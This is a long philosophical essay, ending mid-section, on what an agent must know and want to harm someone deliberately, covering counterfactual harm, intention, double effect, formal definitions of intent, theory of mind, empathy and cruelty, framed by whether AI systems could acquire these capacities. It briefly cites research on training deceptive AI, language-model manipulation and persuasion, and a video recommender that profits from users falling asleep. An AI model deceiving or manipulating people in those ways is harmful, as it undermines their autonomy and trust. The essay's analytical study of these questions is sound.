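# Cognitive prerequisites for deliberate harm and whether AI systems could acquire them

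## What counts as harming someone deliberately

Deliberate harm is harm that an agent aims at, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A debt collector who breaks a cyclist's leg with a bat harms the cyclist deliberately, while a driver who skids on ice and causes the same injury does not. The difference lies in what the agent knew and wanted, so the study of deliberate harm is largely the study of what an agent must be able to think, and what it must want, to harm someone on purpose.

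Philosophers have worked mostly on intention, psychologists on how people understand one another's thoughts and feelings, and primatologists on whether apes do anything similar. The question of deliberate harm now also arises for AI systems, especially language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a system can cause damage, but whether it could harm somebody deliberately depends on which of the relevant capacities it has.

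Suppose an office worker is backstage with a colleague who has stage fright and is about to give a talk. He tells her, falsely, that the audience is hostile. She panics, loses her place and gives a bad talk. He harmed her through the remark's effect on her mind, without touching her or taking anything from her. Whether he did so deliberately depends on his own mental state.

### Harm

To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been, a view philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account. If the worker had kept quiet, his colleague would have been nervous but would have got through her talk. The harm is the difference between that talk and the one she gave. Harm depends on the overall balance, so something can be bad for a person in one respect without harming them on the whole. A dentist's drill hurts, for example, but the patient is better off for it.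 The account also explains how death can harm someone who feels nothing afterwards, since her life would otherwise have gone on happily.

The counterfactual account of harm has trouble with cases where the victim would have been injured anyway. Suppose a man in a rage chokes someone, but would have torn the victim's arms off if he hadn't used the techniques he learned in anger management. The victim is better off choked than dismembered, so the account implies that the choking did not harm him, which is very hard to believe. Some defenders accept this result and treat the choking as a necessary evil. That reply looks weak because the man could have left his victim alone, even though he wouldn't have. The stage-fright case raises the same problem if a second worker was waiting to tell the same lie in case the first one lost his nerve.

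The dispute remains unresolved. Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, argues that no version of the counterfactual account adequately handles such cases. Adam Wingårdh goes further in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He grants that these accounts dominate the field but thinks they fail in most ordinary cases, because it is usually neither true that the victim would have been better off otherwise nor true that he would not have been. This objection might apply to the backstage case, since there may be no fact about how the frightened speaker's talk would have gone.

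These objections are less serious for an account of *deliberate* harm than for an account of harm. They concern whether an outcome was a harm, whereas deliberateness depends on the comparison the agent had in mind. A worker who lies to make his colleague do worse than she would if he kept quiet is aiming at harm, even if someone he doesn't know about would have lied in his place. The case is harder if he knows about the second liar. The everyday judgement that he meant to hurt her then seems a better guide than the definition.

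### Accident, side effect, means and end

The same remark can stand in four different relations to the colleague's panic.

It may be an accident. Perhaps the worker has mixed up this audience with another one, doesn't know that she gets stage fright, and thinks he is giving her a useful warning. He neither intends nor expects her to panic. Psychologists use a similar story about a woman called Grace, who puts powder in a friend's coffee. Grace harms her friend by accident if she thinks the powder is sugar but it is poison. If she thinks it is poison but it is sugar, she has attempted harm and caused none. *Moral reasoning*, a review of this research by Tsoi and Young (2018), reports that adults give more weight to what Grace believed than to what happened to her friend. They judge the failed poisoning less permissible than the accidental one, and they often judge failed attempts to be just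 as wrong as successful ones.

The worker may instead foresee his colleague's panic without aiming at it. Suppose he has a train to catch, and he makes the remark loudly so that the organiser, standing nearby, will cut the question period short. His colleague's panic is then a side effect, because his plan would have worked just as well if she had shrugged the remark off.

Now suppose the two are competing for a promotion and their manager is in the audience. The worker needs his colleague to do badly. Her panic is his means, so his plan fails if she stays calm. He need not enjoy this, and may even feel sorry for her. Finally, suppose he has nothing to gain and simply wants her to suffer. The harm is then his end. Whether that makes him cruel depends on how cruelty is defined. Harm as a means and harm as an end are both deliberate.

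The best-known illustration of the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect is a pair of wartime cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. A terror bomber kills civilians in order to break the enemy's will. A tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The number of deaths may be the same, and equally certain, but only the terror bomber's plan needs them. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause as a side effect a harm that it would be wrong to cause as a means. On plausible versions of it, the tactical bomber still needs a good enough reason and has to keep the deaths as few as possible. Some philosophers deny that the difference ever matters morally, but the distinction can still be used to describe what an agent was doing.

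Aiming at damage does not require ill will. Surgeons amputate limbs to save lives and regret the disability that follows. A dentist who prods a tooth to find where it hurts needs the prodding to cause pain. These patients end up better off than they would have been otherwise, so on the comparative account nobody has harmed them overall. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a case in which the victim ends up worse off: someone shoves a soldier onto a live grenade to shield the others. The soldier's death is a means to saving them, and the person who shoved him may bear him no ill will. This is deliberate harm without malice, which is a reason not to treat "deliberate" and "malicious" as synonyms.

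### What the worker has to know and want

For the remark to be deliberate harm, the worker must have a fair amount in mind at once. He has to believe:

- that his colleague wants the talk to go well;
- that she is afraid of speaking in public;
- that she will take his word for it, and so come to think the audience is hostile when she did not think so before;
- that this new belief will probably set off the fear and spoil the talk.

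He also needs an interest in the talk going badly, whether for the sake of the promotion or because he would like to watch.

If he doesn't know about the stage fright, he is being tactless. If he expects her to laugh, he is teasing and has misjudged her. If he believes everything on the list but has no interest in the result, her panic is at most a side effect of whatever else he was trying to do. The remark doesn't have to be false. A worker could ruin the talk just as deliberately by telling her, truthfully, that a critic she dreads is sitting in the front row. The lie mainly makes it harder for him to claim he was only warning her.

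Nearly everything on the list concerns her mind: a desire, a fear, and a belief that she does not hold yet. Some harm depends instead on a fact about the victim's body. In another scenario that Tsoi and Young describe, someone puts peanuts in a cousin's dish, and the harm is intentional if the cook knows that the cousin is allergic and accidental if not. In one experiment the cook failed, either because the cousin had no allergy or because the peanuts had run out and walnuts went in instead. Participants judged the two failures alike, presumably because the cook meant harm in both. It is an open question how many kinds of harm require knowing a physical fact, such as the allergy, and how many require knowing a mental state, such as the fear in the worker's case.

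### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, feelings and other mental states to others. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether chimpanzees have this ability, called it a theory because nobody can observe another individual's mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do. The worker cannot see his colleague's fear as he can see her notes, so he infers it and then uses that inference to predict how his remark will affect her.

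The worker could make the same prediction more simply. Suppose he has only noticed that she stumbles whenever anyone mentions the audience beforehand. He could then spoil her talk without considering what she believes or fears. This is behaviour reading, which means predicting what others will do from visible cues alone. To an observer, it can look exactly like theory of mind, which causes a good deal of trouble in research on animals and machines.

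To tell the two apart, researchers often use a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject can predict the action of someone who believes something untrue. In the classic version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard, his mother moves it to a drawer without his knowing, and the subject has to say where Maxi will look for it. Younger children typically pick the drawer, where the chocolate is. According to Tsoi and Young, children begin to answer correctly between the ages of three and four. The skill matters for the backstage remark because a liar is trying to create a false belief. The review describes an experiment in which three-year-olds who at first could not lie did so consistently after researchers taught them concepts for mental states. Children who were taught physical concepts instead were less inclined to lie. The training gave the children a means of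 deceiving people, but being able to deceive people doesn't imply wanting to hurt them.

### Two kinds of empathy

In everyday speech empathy is a kindness. Psychologists split it in two, and only one of the halves has much to do with kindness.

Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* notes that the term often covers such knowledge however someone acquires it, so inferring sadness from a diagnosis of depression would count. Cognitive empathy can be thought of as theory of mind applied to feelings. Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels, usually by sharing some of the feeling. Stricter definitions also require awareness that the feeling is really the other person's. If the worker becomes jittery backstage only because his colleague is jittery, and thinks the nerves are his own, that is emotional contagion.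 If he feels sorry for her without feeling any of her fear, that is sympathy. Older definitions were much looser. One from 1969 counted any emotional reaction to another person's emotion as empathy, which would include pleasure at someone's misfortune.

Lanfranchi, Dervy and Angeard (2026) tried to measure cognitive and affective empathy separately in *The development of cognitive and affective empathy from ages 3 to 20*. They showed 90 participants short stories about a character who likes either chocolate or green beans and picks a box with eyes closed. Participants then judged whether the character was happy. In the affective condition, they could see the character's face. In the cognitive condition, a question mark covered the face, and they had to work out the feeling from what the character liked and what was in the box. A child who loves chocolate might have to understand that someone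 else is pleased to get beans. Performance was fairly stable across ages when the face was visible, but older participants were faster and more accurate when it was hidden. These results are better evidence about cognitive empathy than about affective empathy, because recognizing a feeling on someone's face is not the same as sharing it. The researchers also warn that neither condition is a pure measure.

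The worker needs cognitive empathy, or something that serves the same function. He doesn't need affective empathy, which might well hinder him, since feeling some of her dread would give him a reason to keep quiet.

### Being able to and wanting to

Having a capacity is also different from being inclined to use it. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, cite earlier studies of psychopathic offenders who did not empathise spontaneously but did so when researchers encouraged them. These offenders seem to have had the ability but not the inclination. The new study tested 13 patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain. Earlier work had found that such patients were poor at reading other people's emotions. Over 40 rounds, they chose between focusing on the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph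 and describing the child's appearance. They chose feelings 47% of the time, against 37% for healthy participants, and the researchers found no sign that the patients avoided empathy more than others did. With so few patients and a laboratory task, this is weak evidence about daily life, but it suggests that people can be inclined to empathise even when they are poor at it.

A person can be inclined to empathise without wanting to help, or lack that inclination without wanting to hurt anyone. The worker's interest in seeing the talk ruined is a separate motive, and no amount of insight into his colleague would give it to him.

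To assess whether AI systems could harm someone deliberately, we need to ask which of these capacities each kind of harm requires, and which of them AI systems have or could acquire. A language model might predict exactly what the remark would do to a nervous speaker but have no interest in her failing. Evidence that it can make the prediction would not show whether it has that interest.

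## How intended harm differs from foreseen harm

Two workers may tell a colleague the same lie, both expecting her to panic. One is competing with her for a promotion and intends the panic, while the other is hurrying to catch a train and only foresees it. Since their words and expectations are the same, the difference must be in their reasons for speaking, which is where most accounts of intention start.

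### Reasons and plans

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) separates three uses of the word. Someone can intend to give a talk next week, can give a talk intentionally, and can give it with the intention of impressing a manager. Deliberate harm mostly concerns the third use, the intention with which someone acts. Anscombe identifies this intention by repeatedly asking "Why?". The rival would answer that he said the audience was hostile to frighten her, that he wanted to frighten her to spoil the talk, and that he wanted to spoil the talk to get the promotion. He intended everything he gives as an answer. The hurried worker would answer that he wanted the organiser to overhear and cut the questions short, and he would never mention his colleague's panic. Thompson (1998) explains that the answers reverse the order of the agent's reasoning. The rival started from the promotion and worked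 back to the remark.

The adverb "intentionally" covers more than the verb "intend". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts a case of Anscombe's in which a man pumps water into a house for wages and keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He neither wants nor intends to harm anyone, but on the entry's account he poisons the household intentionally. So knowing that someone did something intentionally doesn't settle whether he was aiming at it.

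Wanting a result isn't the same as intending it either. The rival could long for a disaster and do nothing about it. In his 1987 book, Michael Bratman treated intentions as parts of plans and argued that people who intend something have committed themselves to it. They tend to stick to it without reconsidering, and they work out how to bring it about. Their plans should also fit together, and if they think some means is necessary to their end, they should intend the means as well. An observer can look for signs of this commitment. The rival waits until his colleague is about to go on, makes no plans to reassure her, and tries something else if she laughs the remark off. The hurried worker has no reason to do any of this.

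Bratman also discussed the bomber cases. In a passage that Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes, he explained that he was interested in the psychology behind them, which one could accept without giving the distinction between intended and foreseen harm so much moral weight.

Defining intention in terms of plans works poorly for some harm. A worker might blurt out the lie the moment he sees his colleague's hands shake. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a less demanding definition from the legal philosopher Duff, under which an agent intends a result if he wants it, believes that his action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The worker can meet those conditions without having planned anything.

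### Double effect and the problem of closeness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas, who held that someone may kill an attacker in self-defence if he aims to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers set four conditions. The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the reason for acting must be serious enough to make up for the harm. The hurried worker doesn't use his colleague's panic as a means, but he still fails the test because he lies and because catching a train is a poor reason to wreck someone's talk.

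One difficulty for the doctrine is deciding how narrowly an agent may describe his own aims. Someone who pushes a bystander in front of a runaway trolley to save five people further down the line could say that he needed only a heavy body on the track and did not intend the death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not agreed on a solution. Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in something to further his purpose. The man who pushes the bystander does, even if he did not intend the death. The rival backstage can less easily claim that he did not intend the harm, because his colleague's fear is what makes her lose her place.

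### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Courts need a scale that also covers harm nobody aimed at. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962, has four grades of culpability. Spoiling a talk is not a crime, but the grades carry over easily:

- A person causes a result purposely if causing it is his "conscious object". This is the rival's position.
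- He causes it knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow from what he does. The hurried worker is in this position if he is sure that his colleague will panic.
- He causes it recklessly if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. This might fit the hurried worker if he thinks panic likely but not certain.
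- He causes it negligently if he should have been aware of such a risk and wasn't. A worker who has forgotten about the stage fright, after hearing about it several times, might be negligent.

Likelihood matters for knowledge but not for purpose. If the remark has a 70% chance of spoiling the talk, the hurried worker isn't practically certain that it will, so he is at most reckless. The rival acts purposely whether the chance is 70% or 5%.

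The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2* illustrates knowledge without purpose with the example of a child-rights advocate who blows up a factory that relies on child labour. She would prefer not to injure the night guard but is practically certain that he will die. Her lack of purpose is a weak defence, because under the *Model Penal Code* recklessness is enough for guilt wherever the law does not specify a mental state.

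### A test for intention

Computer scientists have looked for a definition of intention exact enough to apply to machines, but they haven't agreed on one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) cites a well-known textbook on multiagent systems that calls the attempt "the road to hell".

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers one of the clearer proposals. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were certain to cause the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still have lit the fire for the money even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

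Suppose the rival gains 10 if the talk fails and 2 if it succeeds, and loses 1 by making the remark. The talk fails with probability 0.7 if he makes the remark and 0.2 if he keeps quiet. Assume also that the remark makes failure more likely only by making his colleague panic.

| What happens | Chance of failure | Expected value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| He makes the remark | 0.7 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 1 = 6.6 |
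| He keeps quiet | 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 |
| He keeps quiet, but the talk goes as it would have gone after the remark | 0.7 | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 |
| He keeps quiet, but she panics as she would have after the remark | 0.7 | 7.6 |
| He keeps quiet, but she sleeps as badly that night as she would have after the remark | 0.2 | 3.6 |

As things stand, he does better to speak. If the talk were going to go just as badly without the remark, silence would be worth 7.6 to him, because he would get the same result without having to speak. That would remove his reason for speaking, so he intended the failure. He also intended her panic, as a means, since he would have no reason to speak if she were going to panic anyway. Ward and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a coffee-fetching robot, which intends to get the beans because it needs them for the coffee.

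Her bad night is a side effect because nothing the rival wants depends on it. Guaranteeing it leaves silence at 3.6, so he still speaks. This holds even if he was sure she would sleep badly. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a causal path runs from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to something the agent values.

The full definition also accounts for luck. Suppose the remark never rescues a talk that would otherwise fail. Then there is a 0.2 probability that the talk fails whatever the rival does (perhaps because the projector is broken), a 0.5 probability that it fails only if he speaks, and a 0.3 probability that it succeeds either way. Ward and colleagues look for a minimal set of circumstances in which guaranteeing the failure would make silence at least as good as speaking. Here that set contains only the circumstances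 in which the remark determines the outcome. Guaranteeing the failure in those circumstances raises the expected value of silence from 3.6 to 7.6, and including the broken projector changes nothing because the talk already fails there. So if the projector was broken, the rival was trying to spoil the talk but did not intentionally cause it to fail.

Minimality also covers mixed motives. Suppose Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to have her friends think well of her and to get the tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would have been enough. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. If she could have all three benefits without giving, she would keep her money, so she intended each of them. She would make the same choice with or without the newsletter, so she did not intend to receive it.

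Whether an agent intends a harm depends on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian.

Beliefs are hard to observe, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test, which checks whether the agent acts differently once the outcome is fixed. Suppose someone tells the rival that the projector is broken and the talk is doomed. If the rival then keeps quiet, he probably wanted the talk to fail. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that always chooses the best option however circumstances change, and that departs from its default only for a strict gain. People don't meet these conditions,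 and it is unclear how closely language models do, though Ward and colleagues tried the test on one.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the definition to a system's design, so that an outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This seems to describe the engineers' intentions, and it leaves open whether the system has any of its own.

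### Where the formal definitions disagree

Ward and colleagues built on an earlier two-step definition from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). An agent intends to affect something, such as how the talk goes, if he would have no reason to act were it already set to turn out the way his action would make it. He then intends whichever of the results he thinks possible is best for him. The rival intends to affect how the talk goes and values failure more than success, so he intends failure under this definition, as he does under Ward and colleagues'.

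The two definitions give different answers when the agent cannot affect the best outcome. Suppose there is a small chance that a fire alarm will cancel the event, the rival cannot change that chance, and he would prefer a cancellation even to a bad talk. On the 2018 definition, he makes the remark intending to get the event cancelled and does not intend the talk to fail, which is backwards. Ward and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that recommends videos and does best when the user falls asleep with the app running. Their definition avoids the problem because it says an agent cannot intentionally cause something that would have happened whatever the agent did.

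The same feature counts against them in the case of the second liar, who will tell the lie if the worker doesn't. If the worker is certain of this, silence is already worth 7.6 to him. If he lies anyway, then on Ward and colleagues' definition he does not intentionally cause the failure, and he must have had some other reason to lie, such as wanting to be the one who did it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case in which Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, Black would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. They hold that Jones intends to kill Smith even if he is certain that Black would have succeeded. Their view seems to match everyday judgement.

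Under both definitions, what a person intends depends on which events the model treats as separate. In one version of the trolley problem, a person can save five people by diverting the trolley onto a loop of side track, where it stops only because it hits a man. If the model treats the collision and the death as separate events, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If the model includes only the death, that person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this, and suggest that the simpler model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The definitions therefore do not solve the problem of closeness.

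What someone intended also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, someone can save George, or can save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, and he saves George. If the only alternative in the model is doing nothing, he intended only to save George. If the model also includes saving Tom and Jim, he intended to spare his shoes.

An odd result follows when an agent both enjoys a harm and profits from it. Suppose either the promotion or the pleasure of watching his colleague panic would have been enough to make the rival speak. If her talk were certain to fail, he would still make the remark for the pleasure. If she were certain to panic, the talk would fail as a result, and he would have no need to speak. He therefore counts as intending the panic but not the failure, although he wanted both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem with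 a student who works for good grades and for the job they lead to. They fixed it by adding her sense of accomplishment to the model as a separate variable. Ward and colleagues' definition has a similar minimality condition, so it probably needs the same fix.

### Why people's judgements of intent are a poor guide

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* notes that courts in common-law countries have often left "intent" undefined and relied on jurors to share a sense of what it means. Experiments suggest that this sense depends on how bad the outcome is.

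The best-known experiment is in Joshua Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003). A company chairman hears that a new program will raise profits and harm the environment. He doesn't care about the environment and starts the program for the money. In another version, the program will help the environment, and he is just as indifferent. By the test of reasons, the effect on the environment is a side effect in both versions, because he acts only for profit. Yet 82% of participants thought the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% thought he had helped it intentionally.

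This need not be a mistake. Knobe later suggested that people compare the chairman's attitude with the one he ought to have. He ought to be reluctant to harm the environment, so his indifference looks like a willingness to harm it. Even on this reading, the word "intentionally" is a bad guide to what he was aiming at. Later studies have often, but not always, found the same effect. Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the Knobe effect*, gave 416 Iranian students 16 different scenarios, 26 students to each, and did not find it. Those groups are small, but a gap as wide as Knobe's should have shown up in them, so the effect may depend on the scenarios or the population.

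The effect poses a problem for the doctrine of double effect. People may think that someone who diverts a trolley to spare a rare wildflower intended to kill the workman on the other track, but that someone who diverts it to save five people only foresaw his death. Yet neither needs the workman to die. People also judge harm less harshly when it is a by-product. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, by Ziano, Wang and colleagues, replicated this finding in preregistered studies. Moral judgements may therefore affect whether people see a harm as a side effect, and seeing it as a side effect may affect how harshly they judge it.

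With animals and machines, a further problem is whether people see a mind there at all. *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) argues that people understand wrongdoing through a template of two minds, an agent who intends and a victim who suffers. It draws on a survey in which people's ratings of minds fell along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). Adult humans scored high on both, animals scored high on experience but low on agency, and Google scored high on agency but low on experience. Gray and colleagues think that people who see one half of the template tend to fill in the other. If so, seeing someone suffer could lead people to see an intending agent where there is none. Medieval European courts may have made a similar mistake when they tried and executed pigs for murder.

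Judgments of harmful robots don't fully fit this pattern. *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (Swiderska and Küster, 2020) reports three experiments about an elderly man who is falling or about to fall. In one, 125 people read that a caregiver robot either attacked him or failed to support him. They attributed less agency and less consciousness to the attacking robot than to the one that failed to help. They were also reluctant to call either act intentional. On a seven-point scale where 7 meant definitely intentional, the attack averaged 2.86 and the failure to help 2.40, and the difference was not significant.

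Another 112 people, who saw pictures, rated a robot attacking with a club 5.89 for intentionality, against 4.71 for one reaching out to help and 4.92 for one that did nothing. They thought the helpful robot more capable of feeling than the attacker, but saw no clear difference in agency or consciousness. In the last experiment, 129 people watched animations in which a robot or a human either kicked the man in the back or ran to help him. They gave the attackers lower ratings for agency, experience and consciousness than the helpers. They rated the kick as more intentional than the help, 6.30 against 4.52, and whether the agent was a robot or a human made no significant difference.

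Swiderska and Küster interpret the lower ratings as dehumanisation, in which people deny a full mind to those who do wrong. The intentionality ratings are more relevant here. People saw hardly any intent in an attack they read about, but readily saw it in attacks they watched. They also rated kicking as more intentional than helping, although running over to a falling man and kneeling beside him is clearly deliberate too. The samples were modest and the robots fictional, but ratings that change this much with the presentation are poor evidence of what a robot intended.

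Participants also rated the man's suffering somewhat lower when the other figure was a robot (5.68) than when it was a human (6.09). Those averages combine the kicking and helping animations, so they are weak evidence that people take a robot's violence less seriously.

### Intending harm and being responsible for it

People are responsible for plenty of harm they never intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much the agent's act raised the probability of the outcome, reduced if the alternative would have been harder for the agent. For the backstage remark this is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, with no reduction because keeping quiet is easier than speaking. The hurried worker gets the same 0.5 as the rival if the probabilities and difficulty are the same, since aims don't affect the measure. The measure also covers culpable ignorance by using the probabilities the agent ought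 to have had, so a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug is not excused by having thought it was safe.

An agent can also intend harm without being responsible for it. A toddler who bites his brother to get a toy intends the bite to hurt, because the pain makes his brother let go. Few people would blame him as they would blame an adult. On many views, he isn't responsible because he doesn't grasp moral reasons. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace argued in 1994 that holding people responsible is fair only if they can understand and apply such reasons and govern their behaviour by them. Even if a medieval pig meant to bite a child, it would not have met this condition, because it could not have understood why biting was wrong.

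Some philosophers disagree and think ill will towards the victim is enough for blame, even in someone who cannot see what is wrong with it. The dispute affects whom it is fair to blame or punish, but the harm can be deliberate either way, because an agent can aim at a harm without understanding that it is wrong.

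## Whether deliberate harm requires a theory of mind

Some deliberate harm may not require the agent to understand that its victim has a mind. Someone who attacks a cyclist with a bat may need to know only how legs break. However, a person could hardly plan to frighten a colleague without some idea of what she fears.

The argument that deliberate harm always requires a theory of mind goes like this:

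1. To harm someone deliberately is to aim at that person's being worse off.
2. An agent can aim at a result only if it can represent that result, or in other words have it in mind.
3. Being worse off consists in suffering or in thwarted desire.
4. Suffering and desire are mental states, so anyone who harms another deliberately must be able to attribute mental states to others.

If this is right, a creature or machine without a theory of mind could do any amount of damage but could not harm anyone deliberately. *Torture*, an entry by CARTA, a research centre on human origins, argues similarly that pain cannot be the motive for an act unless the agent understands that the victim will feel it as pain, so torture is probably unique to humans. CARTA adds that these criteria alone cannot settle that, because researchers have almost no way to test other species for intention or theory of mind.

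### Nell's theory of cruelty

The psychologist Victor Nell made the same connection for cruelty in *Cruelty's rewards* (2006). He defined cruelty as deliberately inflicting physical or psychological pain on a living creature. That requires an intention to inflict pain, which in his view presupposes a theory of mind. He concluded that only humans and their close ancestors have been cruel, starting with *Homo erectus* about 1.5 million years ago. He suggested checking this date by looking for fossil bones that someone had twisted after they broke, while the victim was still alive.

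Most of the article explains why cruelty is rewarding, beginning long before any animal had a theory of mind. Hunts often fail. In one set of observations on an island in Lake Superior, wolves went after moose 131 times and killed only six. Nell argued that predators keep hunting because the signals that precede a meal have become rewarding in themselves. These signals include the prey's struggles and cries and the sight and smell of its blood, which he called the pain-blood-death complex. In his account, human hunters inherited this reward. Once people could intend to cause pain, they could get the same reward from hurting one another, and those who did so gained power by punishing and intimidating others.

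The commentators raised many objections. Albert Bandura pointed to experiments in which signs of a victim's pain usually made people less aggressive, the opposite of what one would expect if the signs were rewarding. Richard Schuster noted that laboratory animals that come to like a signal because it predicts food usually lose interest soon after the food stops. It is therefore unclear why blood should still excite people who buy their meat in shops. Boris Kotchoubey complained that only about a fifth of the references were to empirical studies of brain and behaviour.

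These are serious problems for Nell's evolutionary account of cruelty, but he could still be right about what cruelty requires. The two parts of his theory are hard to reconcile, though. If cries and blood excited predators that had no concept of pain, a taste for the signs of suffering does not depend on a theory of mind. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, observed that Nell made theory of mind a condition of cruelty and then spent much of the article on species without one.

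### The cat and the mouse

Ainslie thought that a cat toying with a mouse might just be playing a game of about the right difficulty, although people tend to imagine that it is enjoying the mouse's distress. He wrote that cats have no theory of mind, so the cat is presumably not imagining the mouse's suffering, let alone trying to cause it.

Jaak Panksepp, a neuroscientist who studied emotion in animals, raised the same case but only asked questions about it. He asked whether it is cruelty when a cat toys with a mouse until it dies, with apparent delight, whether the concept fits animals that may have no desire to hurt anyone, and whether cruelty requires a reflective wish to make another suffer.

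A clockwork mouse that ran and squeaked would help to show whether a cat playing with a real mouse wants it to feel anything. If the cat enjoyed the toy just as much, nothing the cat wanted would depend on the mouse's feelings. Cats chase string, so movement must be much of the attraction. A real mouse's cries might add to the fun, but the cat could like the sound without taking it as a sign of anything.

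So the cat is probably not cruel. But if it kills the mouse to eat it, the harm seems deliberate, because the death is its means to a meal and the mouse would otherwise have gone on living. Nell's definition allows for harm that is deliberate but not cruel. He did not count pain from fighting, killing or war as cruelty, saying that the goal in those cases is the adversary's flight, submission or death.

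Ainslie gave a human example of the difference between causing injury and causing suffering. In the Greek tragedy, Medea kills her children to make their father, Jason, suffer. Her plan depended on knowing what the children meant to him. Someone who killed them to remove two heirs would not have needed to know anything about Jason's feelings or the children's.

### Where the argument breaks down

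The weakest step is the claim that being worse off consists in suffering or thwarted desire. An agent can think of a broken leg or a death as something that happens to a body. A defender of the argument might reply that a broken leg is bad for the cyclist only because it hurts and stops him doing what he wants. That may be right, but the attacker doesn't need to know why injuries are bad, just as people looked for water for thousands of years without knowing what it consists of.

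Someone who aims at an event that turns out badly hasn't necessarily harmed deliberately. Grace, who stirs poison into her friend's coffee believing it is sugar, wants her friend to drink it. But drinking the coffee only leads to the harm, and Grace never had the damage to her friend's body in mind, as the attacker with the bat does. The cat's case is less clear because it may only want the mouse to stop moving, which is the problem of closeness again.

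Manipulation may be another exception. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes the harm that manipulation leads to from "process harm", which lies in subverting someone's ability to decide for themselves. On this view, manipulating people always harms them in one respect, even if they never suffer or lose anything by it, though on the comparative account it would not necessarily harm them overall. This exception does little to support the view that theory of mind is unnecessary, because a manipulator would seem to need more insight into the victim than a violent attacker does. But even that is open to doubt, since *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) concludes that a causal understanding of mental states matters less for persuasion as the setting becomes more natural.

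The claim that an agent must represent what it aims at is much harder to fault. Someone who lashes out from habit, with no result in mind, isn't aiming at anything. But an agent might represent only the outward signs of harm. The psychologist Katy Tapper described a boy called Peter who often hits another boy, John, who then cries and hands over his toys. In time, the sight of John crying may become rewarding in itself because it has often come with toys, and Peter may start hitting other children just to make them cry.

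Peter looks like a bully, but he could have learned all this without supposing that anyone feels pain. If so, his goal is to make John cry, not to cause him pain, and using an onion would work nearly as well as punching him. A boy who wanted John to suffer wouldn't be satisfied with tears from an onion, and would lose interest if he found out that John was only pretending to be in pain. To aim at John's pain, Peter has to think of John as feeling something.

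The argument therefore succeeds for harms that consist in what the victim feels, and fails for harms to the body.

A creature may have something between a full theory of mind and mere generalisations about behaviour. Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, called the choice between those two a false alternative. *Basic social cognition without mindreading* similarly argues that basic social abilities do not require attributing thoughts with particular contents. Peter might grasp that crying, flinching and hiding all go with one bad state that John can be in, without having much idea of what the state is like. It seems reasonable to say that he could aim to put John in that state, and so hurt him deliberately in a limited sense.

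The philosopher Susana Monsó has made a related case about kindness. *Empathy and Morality in Behaviour Readers* argues that a creature could act from a form of empathy without being able to attribute mental states. Many people assume that morality requires this ability, because a moral creature must understand how its actions affect others' well-being. In *Morality without mindreading*, Monsó adds that the emotions of a creature without it could have an identifiable moral content. If distress can move such a creature to help, it could presumably attract another such creature, as it attracts Peter.

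### Agency and prediction

One might instead defend the argument by saying that an agent cannot really aim at anything unless it can think about its own reasons. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds a similar view about moral agency. On her view, an animal may be aware of something as frightening, but a rational agent is also aware that it is afraid and that its fear inclines it to run.

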